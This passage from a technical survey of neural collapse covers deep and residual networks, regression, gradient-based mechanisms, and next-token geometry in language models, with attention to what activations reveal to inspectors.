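The simplex has a lower regularization penalty than the square with one weight layer, as the single-layer theory predicts, but a higher one with three or more. Every matrix in the chain must represent every dimension in use, so each extra dimension adds to the penalty L + 1 times. But making a singular value large adds relatively little when many matrices multiply to produce it. For large L, the penalty is therefore close to L + 1 times the rank, which is the number of non-zero singular values. A line would have an even lower rank than the square, but it cannot separate four classes, because the scores along it are $w_c h$ and the class with the largest $w_c$ would score highest for every positive h.

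The requirement of a gap of at least 1 comes from training without a weight penalty. The weights then keep growing, and their direction settles at a stationary point of this minimisation problem. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) used this fact in *The Implicit Bias of Depth* to study the same kind of linear chain. They proved that full collapse is not the best solution when there are four or more classes and at least three weight layers, or six or more classes and two weight layers. It remains a local optimum, so training can still end there. Súkeník and colleagues had attributed the preference for low rank to the weight penalty, but this result shows that depth alone is enough to produce it.

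Garrod and colleagues also worked out the limit of infinitely many layers. They considered solutions with compact classes, equally long activations and a logit matrix that is positive semi-definite (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues). The best of these solutions spaces all C classes evenly around a circle, however many dimensions are available. This is the two-dimensional softmax code, which a single-layer classifier would adopt if it had only two dimensions. At ordinary depths, networks that ended with rank r separated the classes about as well as single-layer networks with only r dimensions. This suggests that depth also leads to the other softmax codes, but the proof covers only the circle.

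Súkeník and colleagues' low-rank solution works differently because their model includes ReLU, a non-linear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. With ten classes, the solution uses five features, which form exactly ten pairs, and gives each class a different pair. The hidden activations span five dimensions. Full collapse would need ten, because this model has no constant terms and its collapsed class means are perpendicular instead of forming a simplex. The final ReLU restores the missing dimensions, so the last weight layer can still separate all the classes. Under squared-error loss, this solution beats full collapse for six or more classes with at least four weight layers, or for ten or more classes with three.

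Someone inspecting such a layer could easily misread the cosines between classes. Two classes have a cosine of 1/2 if they share a feature and 0 if they don't. The model doesn't include the content of the images, so any assignment of pairs to classes is equally good. "Cat" could share a feature with "truck" and none with "dog", and the higher cosine wouldn't mean that the network treats cats and trucks as similar.

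Only the spacing between classes conflicts with low rank. Súkeník and colleagues proved that the examples of a class still coincide in the last layer of every optimal solution, and their experiments were consistent with this. They attached five fully connected layers to a ResNet-20 and trained it with strong weight decay. In the third of these layers, the class means spanned only eight or nine dimensions on CIFAR-10 and five to seven on MNIST. The classes were compact in all five layers, and training on MNIST produced the arrangement of feature pairs on its own.

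Ordinary training often reaches full collapse even where it isn't optimal. In experiments on the deep unconstrained features model, Súkeník and colleagues found full collapse more often with weak weight decay and wide layers. Garrod and colleagues give a reason for the effect of width. In the special starting arrangement they analyse, each singular value $a$ grows at a rate close to $a^{2L/(L+1)}$ while the logits are small. With two weight layers, a value twice as large as another therefore grows about 2.5 times as fast, which increases the ratio between them. Random starting weights in very wide layers make the singular values grow almost equally at first, so there is little difference to amplify.

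In ResNet-20 networks trained with several fully connected ReLU layers at the end, adding more of these layers lowered the rank of the average logits, and widening them generally raised it. Across 45 MNIST models, lower rank tended to go with worse performance on new images, although some high-rank models did badly too.

### Residual connections

In these models, each layer's output replaces its input. ResNets and transformers (the design behind most language models) instead use residual connections, which add a block's output to its input. A block with zero weights then passes on every dimension unchanged and adds nothing to the penalty on weights. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved that residual connections remove the conflict. In the deep networks they analyse, every global optimum is approximately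 collapsed in the last layer, and the approximation improves with depth.

The argument is easiest to follow with single numbers. Suppose a network has to multiply its input by e, about 2.72, using B residual blocks that each multiply by 1 + x. Each x can be about 1/B, so the sum of the squared weights is also about 1/B, which is 0.1 for ten blocks and 0.01 for a hundred. Without residual connections, each of the B layers would need a weight close to 1, and the sum would be about B. Moving the activations to their best positions in a deep residual network therefore adds almost nothing to the weight penalty. That leaves only the penalty on the last weight matrix, a single-layer problem whose solution is a simplex. The distance from exact collapse shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt B$.

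This result still leaves the middle of the network largely unexplained. The 2025 theorem extends to any fixed number of layers at the end, such as the last five, but not to a fixed fraction, such as the last tenth. This is because the construction in the proof moves training examples to their final positions one at a time, using a separate group of blocks for each. Halfway through, half the examples would be in place and the rest would not have moved. Súkeník and colleagues expect real networks to process all examples at once, so that classes become compact gradually, but they have not proved this.

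With constant weight decay, the theorem also requires the fully connected part of each block to contain one weight matrix, whereas standard transformers have two. With two matrices, a block in the simple example multiplies by $1+x^2$, and the total weight-decay penalty no longer falls as the number of blocks grows. Súkeník and colleagues recover their result by weakening the weight decay with depth in every layer but the last. They also describe a dataset on which networks of this kind do not approach collapse under constant weight decay. The theorem further requires each input to determine its label, which rules out ordinary next-word training.

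Their experiments used networks with 2 to 34 blocks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of film reviews. The last layer came closer to collapse as they added blocks, but they did not report how collapse developed across the hidden layers.

Much of the disagreement between the theories therefore comes from the difference between plain chains and residual networks. Garrod and colleagues note that most of the networks in the original 2020 experiments had residual connections, and that VGG, which has none, showed the weakest collapse. They present this as a promising explanation for why low-rank solutions did not appear in those experiments, but they have not tested it directly.

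### Networks that predict numbers

Equal spacing also depends on the targets being separate classes. There is no reason for a network that estimates someone's age from a photograph to place 30 as far from 31 as from 80. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) adapted the idea of collapse to this kind of task, called regression.

For a network that predicts t numbers, they look first at the t directions along which a layer's activations vary most. If the columns of U are these directions and Σ is the covariance of the activations, the share of the variation that lies outside them is

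$$1-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(U^\top\Sigma U)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

In a collapsed layer, this share is close to zero. The similarities between activations also match those between targets, and the layer's weights respond mainly to the same t directions. A linear function of the activations predicts the targets almost as well as the whole network.

Rangamani and Unal trained eight-layer fully connected networks to control simulated robots. They also trained ResNets to estimate either people's ages from their faces or speed and steering angle from driving images. In every case, several layers near the output met all four conditions together, but the earlier layers did not. If collapse were complete in the driving network, a pedestrian in the image could affect the late layers only by changing the predicted speed or steering angle.

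These networks used fewer than t dimensions when the targets were redundant. In one dataset, the targets were four measurements of how long the same program took to run on a graphics processor. The collapsed layers used about one dimension because the four measurements were nearly identical. The geometry of a late layer can therefore show how many independent quantities a network has learned to predict.

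Collapse in regression also required enough weight decay. With too little, the driving networks still had low errors on both training and test images, but their activations varied in many more directions and did not line up with the weights. So low error alone is poor evidence that a hidden layer has collapsed.

### Inferring activations from weights and gradients

Researchers have proposed two mechanisms that could produce collapse in hidden layers. Both connect a layer's activations to its weights and gradients, so they might also help identify which directions in a layer matter.

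One mechanism involves the average gradient outer product. Let $h_i$ be a layer's activation for training example i, and let $f_c$ be the network's output for class c, as a function of that activation. The gradient $\nabla f_c(h_i)$ points in the direction that raises this output fastest. The average gradient outer product is the d × d matrix

$$M=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{c=1}^C \nabla f_c(h_i)\,\nabla f_c(h_i)^\top.$$

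The number $v^\top M v$ measures how strongly the outputs respond, on average, to a small movement along a unit vector v. Multiplying activations by M, or by its square root, preserves differences along directions that affect the outputs and shrinks differences along the others.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and a network's single output is the first coordinate, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so M keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. It maps two cats at (1, 0.7) and (1, −0.4) to the same point, (1, 0). The same thing happens whenever a linear function $f(h)=B^\top h$ fits the labels exactly. Then $M=BB^\top$, so $Mh=BB^\top h=By$, which depends only on the label y, and multiplying by M once removes all the variation within each class.

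Beaglehole and colleagues tested this mechanism in an artificial system, the deep recursive feature machine. At each layer, the system fits a flexible non-linear predictor to the labels, multiplies the activations by the square root of that predictor's M, and then applies a random non-linear map. Unlike a normal network, it never trains the layers together. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the activations were close to a collapsed simplex after 18 layers. The multiplication accounted for all the reduction in within-class spread, and the random maps increased it. Multiplying by this matrix is therefore enough to cause collapse in a system designed around it.

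The case for ordinary networks relies on the neural feature ansatz, the observation that $W^\top W$ is approximately proportional to the M of the layer's input. Beaglehole and colleagues decomposed each weight matrix by singular values, $W=USV^\top$. Because $W^\top W$ depends only on S and V, they measured how much of the collapse happens when a layer applies $SV^\top$ and how much happens afterwards. In fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on three datasets, most of the collapse happened when the layer applied $SV^\top$.

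The cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and M, computed over all their entries, averaged 0.74 both for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and for fully connected networks on MNIST. Beaglehole and colleagues estimate that unrelated directions would give at most about 0.04. The relationship is clearly real but not exact, and they demonstrated it for small starting weights. They did not train an ordinary network in a way that breaks the match, which would test more directly whether the match causes collapse.

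Where the ansatz holds, the leading eigenvectors of $W^\top W$ would approximate the directions in the layer's input that most affect the output, and an inspector could compute them without running the model on any data. The weakest eigenvectors would show what the layer discards, which could be a reason to read an earlier layer instead. The eigenvectors don't identify the concepts they represent, so building a probe for a particular concept from gradients also requires labelled examples.

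The other proposed mechanism connects activations directly to gradients of the loss. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, consider a layer that computes $h_b=Wh_a$. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to its input and output, with the sign reversed so that they point towards lower loss. Their canonical representation hypothesis holds that training makes the following matrices proportional:

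$$\mathbb E[h_ah_a^\top]\propto\mathbb E[g_ag_a^\top]\propto W^\top W,\qquad \mathbb E[h_bh_b^\top]\propto\mathbb E[g_bg_b^\top]\propto WW^\top,$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over training examples. The largest activations, the largest gradients and the largest weights would all lie along the same directions.

Ziyin and colleagues explain this as a balance between noise and weight decay. Training estimates gradients from small batches of examples, so each step contains some noise. The noise makes activations spread out along the directions in which gradients are large, while weight decay shrinks them. On the output side, the activations stop changing on average when

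$$\eta z^2\,\mathbb E[g_bg_b^\top]+z\left(\mathbb E[g_bh_b^\top]+\mathbb E[h_bg_b^\top]\right)=2\lambda\,\mathbb E[h_bh_b^\top],$$

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and z the average squared length of $h_a$. The first term comes from noise and the second from learning. If the weights have also settled at a local minimum, the learning term is proportional to $WW^\top$, and the three matrices on the output side align. The proof assumes that the lengths of activations and gradients hardly vary between examples.

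The hypothesis's conditions also conflict with each other, as Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge. Exact alignment in every direction requires weight updates with no random variation, but training on small batches introduces it. They expect the hypothesis to hold better in later layers, where the updates involve fewer directions. They predict that when only some of the relations hold, the matrices' eigenvalues will follow power laws instead of being proportional.

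The hypothesis is provably equivalent to neural collapse in the last layer of activations when a classifier fits its labels exactly and the gradients of the loss with respect to the outputs are equally strong in every direction. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, all six pairs of matrices had correlations above 0.7 in the final fully connected layers. In a six-layer fully connected network, all six relations were strong under heavy weight decay, but only some were under light weight decay.

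The evidence from language models is thinner. Ziyin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters on web text and compared activations with gradients at the outputs of its attention heads, the parts that combine information from different words. The activation and gradient matrices were more similar than random matrices of about the same rank, which had a correlation of 0.14. From the third layer on, the eigenvalues of the activation matrix were roughly proportional to those of the gradient matrix. In the second layer they grew as the square of the gradient eigenvalues, and in the first as the cube. If one direction in the first layer had twice the average squared gradient of another, it would therefore have about eight times the activation variance, so variance would exaggerate the difference in importance.

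Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often assume that these are also the most important. Where activations and gradients do align, the hypothesis supports this assumption, if the important directions are those to which the training loss is most sensitive. Activations should not vary along directions that don't affect the loss. An inspector could then use activations to find which directions affect the loss, without computing gradients.

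But perfect alignment would make individual concepts harder to pick out with this method. Ziyin and colleagues proved that if all six relations hold exactly, each of these matrices has equal eigenvalues inside some subspace and zero eigenvalues outside it. Principal component analysis can then find the subspace, but every set of perpendicular axes inside it fits equally well. For the three-class simplex, variance is equal in every direction of the plane, so the covariance matrix doesn't show where any of the classes lies.

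## What happens in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a last-layer activation from the preceding text, called the context, and then scores every token as a possible continuation. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text, minimises the cross-entropy of these scores. Researchers can therefore group activations by the token that came next and look for the four properties of collapse, as they do with the classes in an image classifier.

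Next-token prediction breaks all the usual conditions for collapse. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but its smallest version has 768 dimensions, too few to fit a simplex with one vertex per token. Even with balanced classes, the best arrangement would be a softmax code. Tokens also differ enormously in frequency. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that researchers generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the average token occurs about 16,000 times, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

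Contexts also have several valid continuations. *Linguistic Collapse* gives the example of "Once upon a time", which opens more than half the sequences in TinyStories. A comma follows in only three-quarters of these cases, so even a perfect model would be wrong a quarter of the time. Its training error cannot reach zero, which means the terminal phase of training never begins. Developers also usually train language models on the same text only a few times, but train image classifiers on each example far more often.

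The derivation of the simplex relied on swapping classes of equal size and on labels that put all their weight on one answer. Neither condition holds for language models, so whether anything like collapse happens in them is mostly an empirical question.

### The first large measurement

For *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan trained 230 language models on TinyStories. The models had 3.4 to 205 million parameters, one to twelve layers, and activations of 64 to 1,024 dimensions. Training ran for up to ten passes through the stories, with weak or strong weight decay. The classes were the 29,233 tokens that occur in the stories.

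Larger models also predict better, so a correlation between collapse and low loss could be due to size alone. To control for size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one two-layer model, varying only the order of the training data. The last column of the table shows what share of the variation in these copies' loss on new text each measure accounts for.

| Property | Trend in larger, longer-trained models | R² with loss at fixed size |
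|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes (NC1) | Falls | 0.19 |
| Equal lengths of class means (NC2) | Improves | 0.03 |
| Equal angles between class means (NC2) | Angles vary more in larger models | 0.22 |
| Even spread of class means over a sphere | Improves | 0.49 |
| Alignment of weights with class means (NC3) | No consistent change | 0.32 |
| Agreement with the nearest-mean rule (NC4) | Rises | 0.49 |

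The evidence is strongest for the nearest-mean rule and the even spread over a sphere, which both improve with scale and correlate with lower loss among models of the same size. Increasing weight decay strengthened most of the properties, as it does in image classifiers. Among models of the same size, the evidence linking within-class spread to loss is weak, with a p-value of 0.0485 in a set of seven tests. All 21 copies were small models trained on a single pass through the data.

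The trend in within-class spread looks more impressive, but it depends on an awkward measure. For two classes c and c′, with variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_{c'}^2$, it is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^4}.$$

The standard version divides by the squared distance. Wu and Papyan chose the fourth power to give more weight to pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, but this makes the result depend on the overall size of the activations. Doubling every activation cuts their measure to a quarter but leaves the standard one unchanged. Since the class means got longer in wider models and with more training, part of the trend may come from length alone. Abrahao (2026) withdrew an earlier result of this kind in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. Spread had seemed to change by two orders of magnitude across pretrained models of different sizes when measured with the fourth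 power, but there was no consistent trend with the standard measure.

Abrahao also warns against using the average cosine between class means as evidence of a simplex. Because centred class means sum to zero, any set of $C$ class means with equal lengths has an average cosine of $-1/(C-1)$. The relevant measure is how much the cosines vary. In Wu and Papyan's models, this variation grew with model size, apparently because some pairs of tokens overlapped much more than others.

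Evidence from larger models has a similar problem. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the overlaps between output weight vectors, one for each token, in four families of pretrained models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared cosine was close to 1/d, where d is the dimension of the vectors. Both random directions and an equiangular tight frame with many more vectors than dimensions would give this value, so the measurement rules out strong bunching but doesn't show that the vectors have any special arrangement.

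### Geometry from shared continuations

A different theory starts from the fact that contexts allow several continuations. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia et al., 2024) represents the training text as a table, the support matrix S, with a row for each of V tokens and a column for each of m distinct contexts. An entry is 1 if the token follows the context anywhere in the text and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average from its entries gives the centred support matrix $\tilde S$.

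They then use the unconstrained features model, with one free activation for each distinct context, and let the weight penalty λ go to zero. As with one-hot labels, the problem reduces to finding a logit matrix with a low nuclear norm. The optimal logits approach

$$L \approx L_{\text{in}} + r\,L_{\text{mm}},$$

where r grows without limit. The first part stays finite and sets the relative probabilities of the tokens that can follow a context. The second part separates those tokens from all the others. It has the smallest nuclear norm among matrices that give a context's possible tokens equal logits and every other token a logit at least 1 lower. The centred support matrix $\tilde S$ always meets these requirements. It is the exact solution if $UV^\top$, formed from the decomposition below, is negative wherever S is zero, and Zhao and colleagues found that it was a good approximation more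 generally.

The geometry comes from the singular value decomposition

$$\tilde S = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

In the limit, the tokens' weight vectors are the rows of $U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and the contexts' activations are the rows of $V\Sigma^{1/2}$, up to a rotation and a common scale. Each singular value contributes one axis, and the matching columns of $U$ and $V$ give the positions of the tokens and contexts, respectively, along that axis.

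Take a language with three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "ran", and three contexts. "I fed the" continues with "cat" 70 per cent of the time and with "dog" otherwise. "I walked the" continues with "cat" 10 per cent of the time and with "dog" otherwise. "The horse" always continues with "ran". With tokens and contexts in that order,

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tilde S=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1\\1&1&-1\\-2&-2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

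The only non-zero singular value is $\sqrt2$. Its left singular vector is $(1,1,-2)/\sqrt6$ and its right singular vector is $(1,1,-1)/\sqrt3$. Their product is negative wherever S is zero, so the solution is exact. In the limit, all the weight and activation vectors lie on one line. "Cat" and "dog" have the same weight vector, while the vector for "ran" points the other way and is twice as long. The activations for "I fed the" and "I walked the" point in the same direction, opposite to that of "The horse".

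The first two contexts end up aligned because they allow the same tokens, even though they make different predictions. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse. The predictions still differ in the finite part of the logits, where "cat" scores 0.85 higher than "dog" after "I fed the" and 2.20 lower after "I walked the". These differences stay fixed as r grows, so they make up a shrinking share of the activation.

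This takes a very long time. If r is 10, the model gives "ran" a probability below 1 in 40,000 after either of the first two contexts, but when these logits are split into weights and activations at the lowest penalty, the activations for the two contexts have a cosine of only 0.73. At r = 100 the cosine is 0.97, but the probability of "ran" is then about $10^{-44}$, and no language model trained on ordinary text is close to that certain.

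Ordinary neural collapse is a special case of the theory, in which each context allows exactly one token and the contexts cover all tokens equally. The weight vectors then form a simplex. They also form a simplex if the contexts cover every possible set of k tokens once, and each context's activation then points in the direction of the sum of its tokens' vectors. Real text is much less symmetric, so tokens that share many contexts get similar vectors.

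Zhao and colleagues tested this on small transformers. They trained a four-layer model on a simplified set of stories with 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts, until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. The similarities between its activations closely matched those calculated from the text alone using the theory. The contexts "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had nearly aligned activations, and verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" had similar weight vectors. A twelve-layer transformer trained on 100 unsimplified stories showed the same general pattern.

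The singular vectors can also reveal categories that nobody labelled. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, constructed sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is ..." and found that the leading singular vector separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. With squared-error loss and small starting weights, a network learns the axis with singular value σ after a time proportional to 1/σ, so it learns broad distinctions before fine ones. A two-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy followed the same order. It learned "animals" and "plants" within 20 passes through the data but needed 40 to 200 for distinctions such as "lives in water".

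On more natural text, people could make little sense of single axes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found recognisable groups only by combining the signs of the five to seven leading axes. One combination picked out past-tense verbs, and others proper names, months or numbers. They also found meaningful groups in GPT-2. They judged the groups by looking at the highest-scoring words in each, so their results show that meaningful groups exist but not how reliably this method finds them.

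The theory may not apply to large models because it assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, and training that continues until the loss reaches its lowest possible value. The support matrix S also gives a continuation that occurs once the same value as one that occurs a thousand times. If "I fed the ran" appeared once in the training text as a typing error, it would change S and therefore the predicted geometry. A longer text would also change some zeros in S to ones because rare continuations would have more chances to occur.

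### An information floor

Abrahao measured how far 14 pretrained models are from collapse. The models come from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao recorded activations from the layer before the last while the models read Wikipedia articles. He grouped the activations by the token that came next, and grouped the tokens into ten categories by clustering their mean activations. The total variance then splits exactly into three parts: variation among contexts with the same next token, among tokens of the same category, and among categories.

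| Model | Same next token | Tokens within a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In a fully collapsed model, the first column would be zero. The values range from 79 to 91 per cent in every model except GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost on one line. They do not consistently fall as models get larger, and they hardly change when the analysis covers about 25,000 tokens instead of 500. Adding parameters therefore seems unlikely to produce full collapse.

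To explain why some spread has to remain, Abrahao proved a lower limit, the information floor. The theorem concerns a category with two tokens, a and b, whose weight vectors differ by $u=w_a-w_b$. Let $q(h)$ be the probability of a given that the next token is a or b, and let $\bar q$ be its average over the category's contexts. The conditional information I is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q(h)$ from $\bar q$, which measures how much the context changes the choice between a and b. Let D be the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Then

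$$D \ \ge\ \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{\|u\|^2}\,I.$$

The proof has three steps. First, if the context carries information about the choice, q must vary across contexts, with variance at least $\bar q(1-\bar q)I$. Second, q is a logistic function of $\langle u,h\rangle$ and changes at most a quarter as fast, so $\langle u,h\rangle$ must have at least 16 times the variance of q. Third, $\langle u,h\rangle$ can vary only if h does. The theorem assumes only that the model computes its logits linearly from h and then applies softmax, so it holds however the model was trained. For categories with more than two tokens, the corresponding lower bound is still a conjecture.

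In the toy language, suppose "I fed the" and "I walked the" are equally common. The probability of "cat" is 0.7 after the first and 0.1 after the second, so $\bar q$ is 0.4 and I is 0.205. The floor is $0.79/\|u\|^2$. The difference between the two tokens' logits has a variance of 2.32, almost three times the theorem's minimum of 0.79.

The floor allows considerable collapse. If a category's tokens always have the same relative probabilities, I is zero and the category's activations can coincide, because the weight vectors alone can produce a fixed preference. Activations can also collapse along every direction that doesn't affect the choice. Doubling $\|u\|$ reduces the floor to a quarter of its value.

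The information floor sets a minimum for absolute spread, whereas neural collapse is usually about the ratio of within-class spread to the distances between classes. As r grows from 10 to 100 in the toy language, the squared distance between the first two activations stays near 3, but their average squared length grows from about 5.5 to 48. The two activations therefore become almost parallel even though the floor holds throughout. So the floor does not contradict subspace collapse, and the paper's title is too strong if "collapse" means that this ratio becomes negligible. For models with realistic training times and weight penalties, the floor is still a good reason to expect substantial spread.

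Abrahao then tested whether real models follow the pattern. In four models, the variance of the logit difference exceeded its floor for all 286 pairs of tokens, as the theorem guarantees. But the median variance was 21 times the floor, so the theorem's requirement explains only a small part of the variance.

A less automatic result is that the mean activations of tokens in the same category were farther apart in categories where the choice of token depended more on context. The correlation was positive in all 16 combinations of model and method of dividing tokens into categories. With more than ten categories, the rank correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.85. Estimates of context dependence from one model also predicted the distances in another, with a median correlation of 0.76, so the result does not just come from computing both quantities from the same weights. The total spread in a category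 showed no such relationship. Most of that spread is among contexts with the same next token, and the floor does not explain its size.

Weight decay affects these models too. The total penalty on the weight vectors of a category with s tokens includes s times the squared length of their average. For an average of a given length, this term is therefore 200 times as large in a category with 2,000 tokens as in one with ten. Abrahao combined this penalty with the token frequencies to derive a distorted version of SELI, and found in four models that categories with more tokens tended to have shorter average weight vectors, as predicted. However, the lengths fell much more slowly than in the simplified theory.

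### During and after pretraining

Image classifiers collapse late in training, but language models show their strongest category structure early. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories started at about 3 per cent and peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand training steps. It then fell to about 6 per cent, and in four of six model sizes it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Abrahao set four criteria in advance for a second model family, OLMo-2, and the results met three. In OLMo-2, the share was 20 per cent after a billion tokens, 8 per cent after 21 billion and 11 per cent after 4 trillion. This partial recovery differs from the steady loss of category structure that *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes in synthetic languages. A probe that relies on broad word categories could work differently at different points in training, even though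 the model's loss falls steadily.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise and fall with a different measure, effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the activations use from how evenly their variance is distributed. In OLMo-2 and Pythia, effective rank dropped at the start of training, grew two- to threefold, and then fell again as performance on downstream tasks improved.

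They also tested which directions in OLMo-2 7B's activations the model needs to answer a set of multiple-choice science questions. It answered 97 per cent correctly, and did equally well after they removed the 50 directions with the most variance. When they kept only those 50, it scored 31 per cent. In a collapsed classifier with 51 balanced classes, the 50 directions with the most variance would contain everything the classifier uses. An inspector who studies only the highest-variance directions in a language model could miss most of what its answers depend on.

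Most models people use have gone through post-training, which is further training that teaches them to follow instructions, refuse some requests or solve problems. Evidence about its effect on geometry is sparse and inconsistent. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that training on example answers and on human preferences increased effective rank, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for example answers in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*. Over four successive rounds of training on general instructions, mathematics, code and safety, effective rank as a share of the available dimensions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. They mostly trained small add-on matrices in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and these figures come from a single model family,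 so the two results may not be comparable.

Neither study measured the four properties, and effective rank is a poor substitute. A perfect simplex of 1,000 balanced classes has equal variance in 999 directions, so its effective rank is 999. A falling rank could mean that a model is moving away from a simplex.

Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model to sort text into a few classes, as developers do when they build content filters, is not enough to make collapse return. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested this with BERT-Base, an older language model, on detecting toxic comments and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The within-class spread fell during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

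### Which parts carry over

Evidence from small models trained on simple stories suggests that language models tend to follow the nearest-mean rule and spread their class means evenly. However, the contexts that precede the same token do not all collapse to one activation. They usually support different predictions about what else might have come next, and a model that gave them identical activations would have to make the same prediction after each.

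Language models also lack the equal angles, which may help with inspection. Next-token training puts interchangeable words such as "cat" and "dog" close together, whereas a simplex would put "cat" as far from "dog" as from "ran". Someone reading the activations can use those similarities, but they mainly reflect which words can follow. Two contexts that allow the same next words could still differ in something an overseer cares about, such as whether the speaker is lying.

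The simplex therefore can't support the claim that collapse makes language models easier to inspect. Subspace collapse is the closest substitute, but the evidence for it so far comes from small transformers trained almost to the lowest possible loss. None of these studies measured the four properties in the large post-trained models that overseers most need to inspect.

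## What information survives collapse

In a fully collapsed classifier, the last-layer activation identifies only the label. The classes are all equally far apart, so trucks are as far from cars as from dogs. With ten equally common classes, the activation carries at most 3.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 10), however many dimensions it has. This is a problem for oversight because an overseer usually wants to know something that was not a training label.

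Language models seem to avoid part of this problem because contexts with the same possible next words get similar activations. This similarity comes from contexts that appear in the training text with several continuations, but long contexts rarely repeat. A 1,000-word passage usually occurs once, followed by one word, so it has a one-hot label, the kind that favours a simplex.

### Semantic structure before the simplex

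In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis trained small transformers on three artificial languages in which every input had one correct answer, but different answers could have something in common.

In the first language, each of the 800 inputs describes a coloured shape. An input consists of a unique ID number, a colour variant such as "dark red", and a shape variant such as "small circle". Its label names the combination of colour and shape, such as "red circle", and two colours and four shapes make eight labels. The loss treats these labels as unrelated, so it does not reward placing red circles nearer to red squares than to blue squares.

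Throughout training, the researchers calculated the inner products between last-layer activations and correlated them with two templates, which are tables of predicted similarities between all pairs of inputs. In the semantic template, the similarity is the number of attributes that two inputs share (2, 1 or 0). In the label template, it is 1 if the inputs have the same label and 0 otherwise, which is the pattern that full collapse would produce.

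After about 30 passes through the data, the activations closely matched the semantic template, with correlations near 1 in some models. By 10,000 passes, they had moved most of the way to the label template. Larger models matched the semantic template better at first and the label template better at the end, so the early semantic structure doesn't come from a shortage of dimensions.

These correlations are easy to misread because the two templates overlap. Pairs with the same label have the highest similarity in both, so even a perfectly collapsed model would have a correlation of 0.71 with the semantic template. The researchers repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels, which would all be equally similar in a simplex. The match with the semantic template still rose early and fell later.

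Sentences in the second language have a subject, a verb and an object. Subjects and verbs each belong to one of ten categories, and the two categories together determine which objects can follow. Some verb categories are much more common than others, so the label template uses SELI, the version of collapse for unequal classes. In the third language, brackets mark a tree structure, and the tree determines which earlier word the last word's category depends on. Both languages produced an early semantic peak followed by a decline.

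The decline was less complete in these two languages. In the third, semantic groups were still faintly visible after 10,000 passes, and models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept the most semantic structure. That language had 16 labels, and a simplex of 16 vectors needs 15 dimensions, so the 8-dimensional models could not form one.

In the colour and shape language, semantic similarities could also persist in the early and middle layers, while the label pattern was strongest near the output. In the other two languages, the upper layers often showed both patterns strongly, so an inspector can't assume that semantic structure is always clearest in early layers.

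### Why shared attributes matter early

The researchers reproduced the same sequence in a much simpler model they call a spherical bag-of-words. It adds the learned vectors for the items in an input, rescales the sum to unit length and applies a linear classifier. When training changes the vector for "red" to improve the answer for one red circle, the representations of all other red inputs move too, while changing the vector for a unique ID moves the representation of only one input.

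To analyse this, they fixed the classifier's weight vectors as a simplex, the columns of a matrix W. Let m be the number of inputs per label, and let B be a table with a row for each attribute and a column for each label, containing 1 where the label has the attribute. The entries of $B^\top B$ then count the attributes that two labels share. If the model starts with nearly equal probabilities for all labels, and with activations of similar length that barely align with the right weight vectors, the first training step changes the activations approximately in proportion to the columns of

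$$W\left(I+mB^\top B\right).$$

The identity matrix I comes from the unique IDs, and the other term from the shared attributes. With five inputs per label, a red circle moves towards its own label's weight vector with strength 11. It also moves towards the weight vectors of the four labels that share one attribute with it, each with strength 5, and gets no push towards those of the other three.

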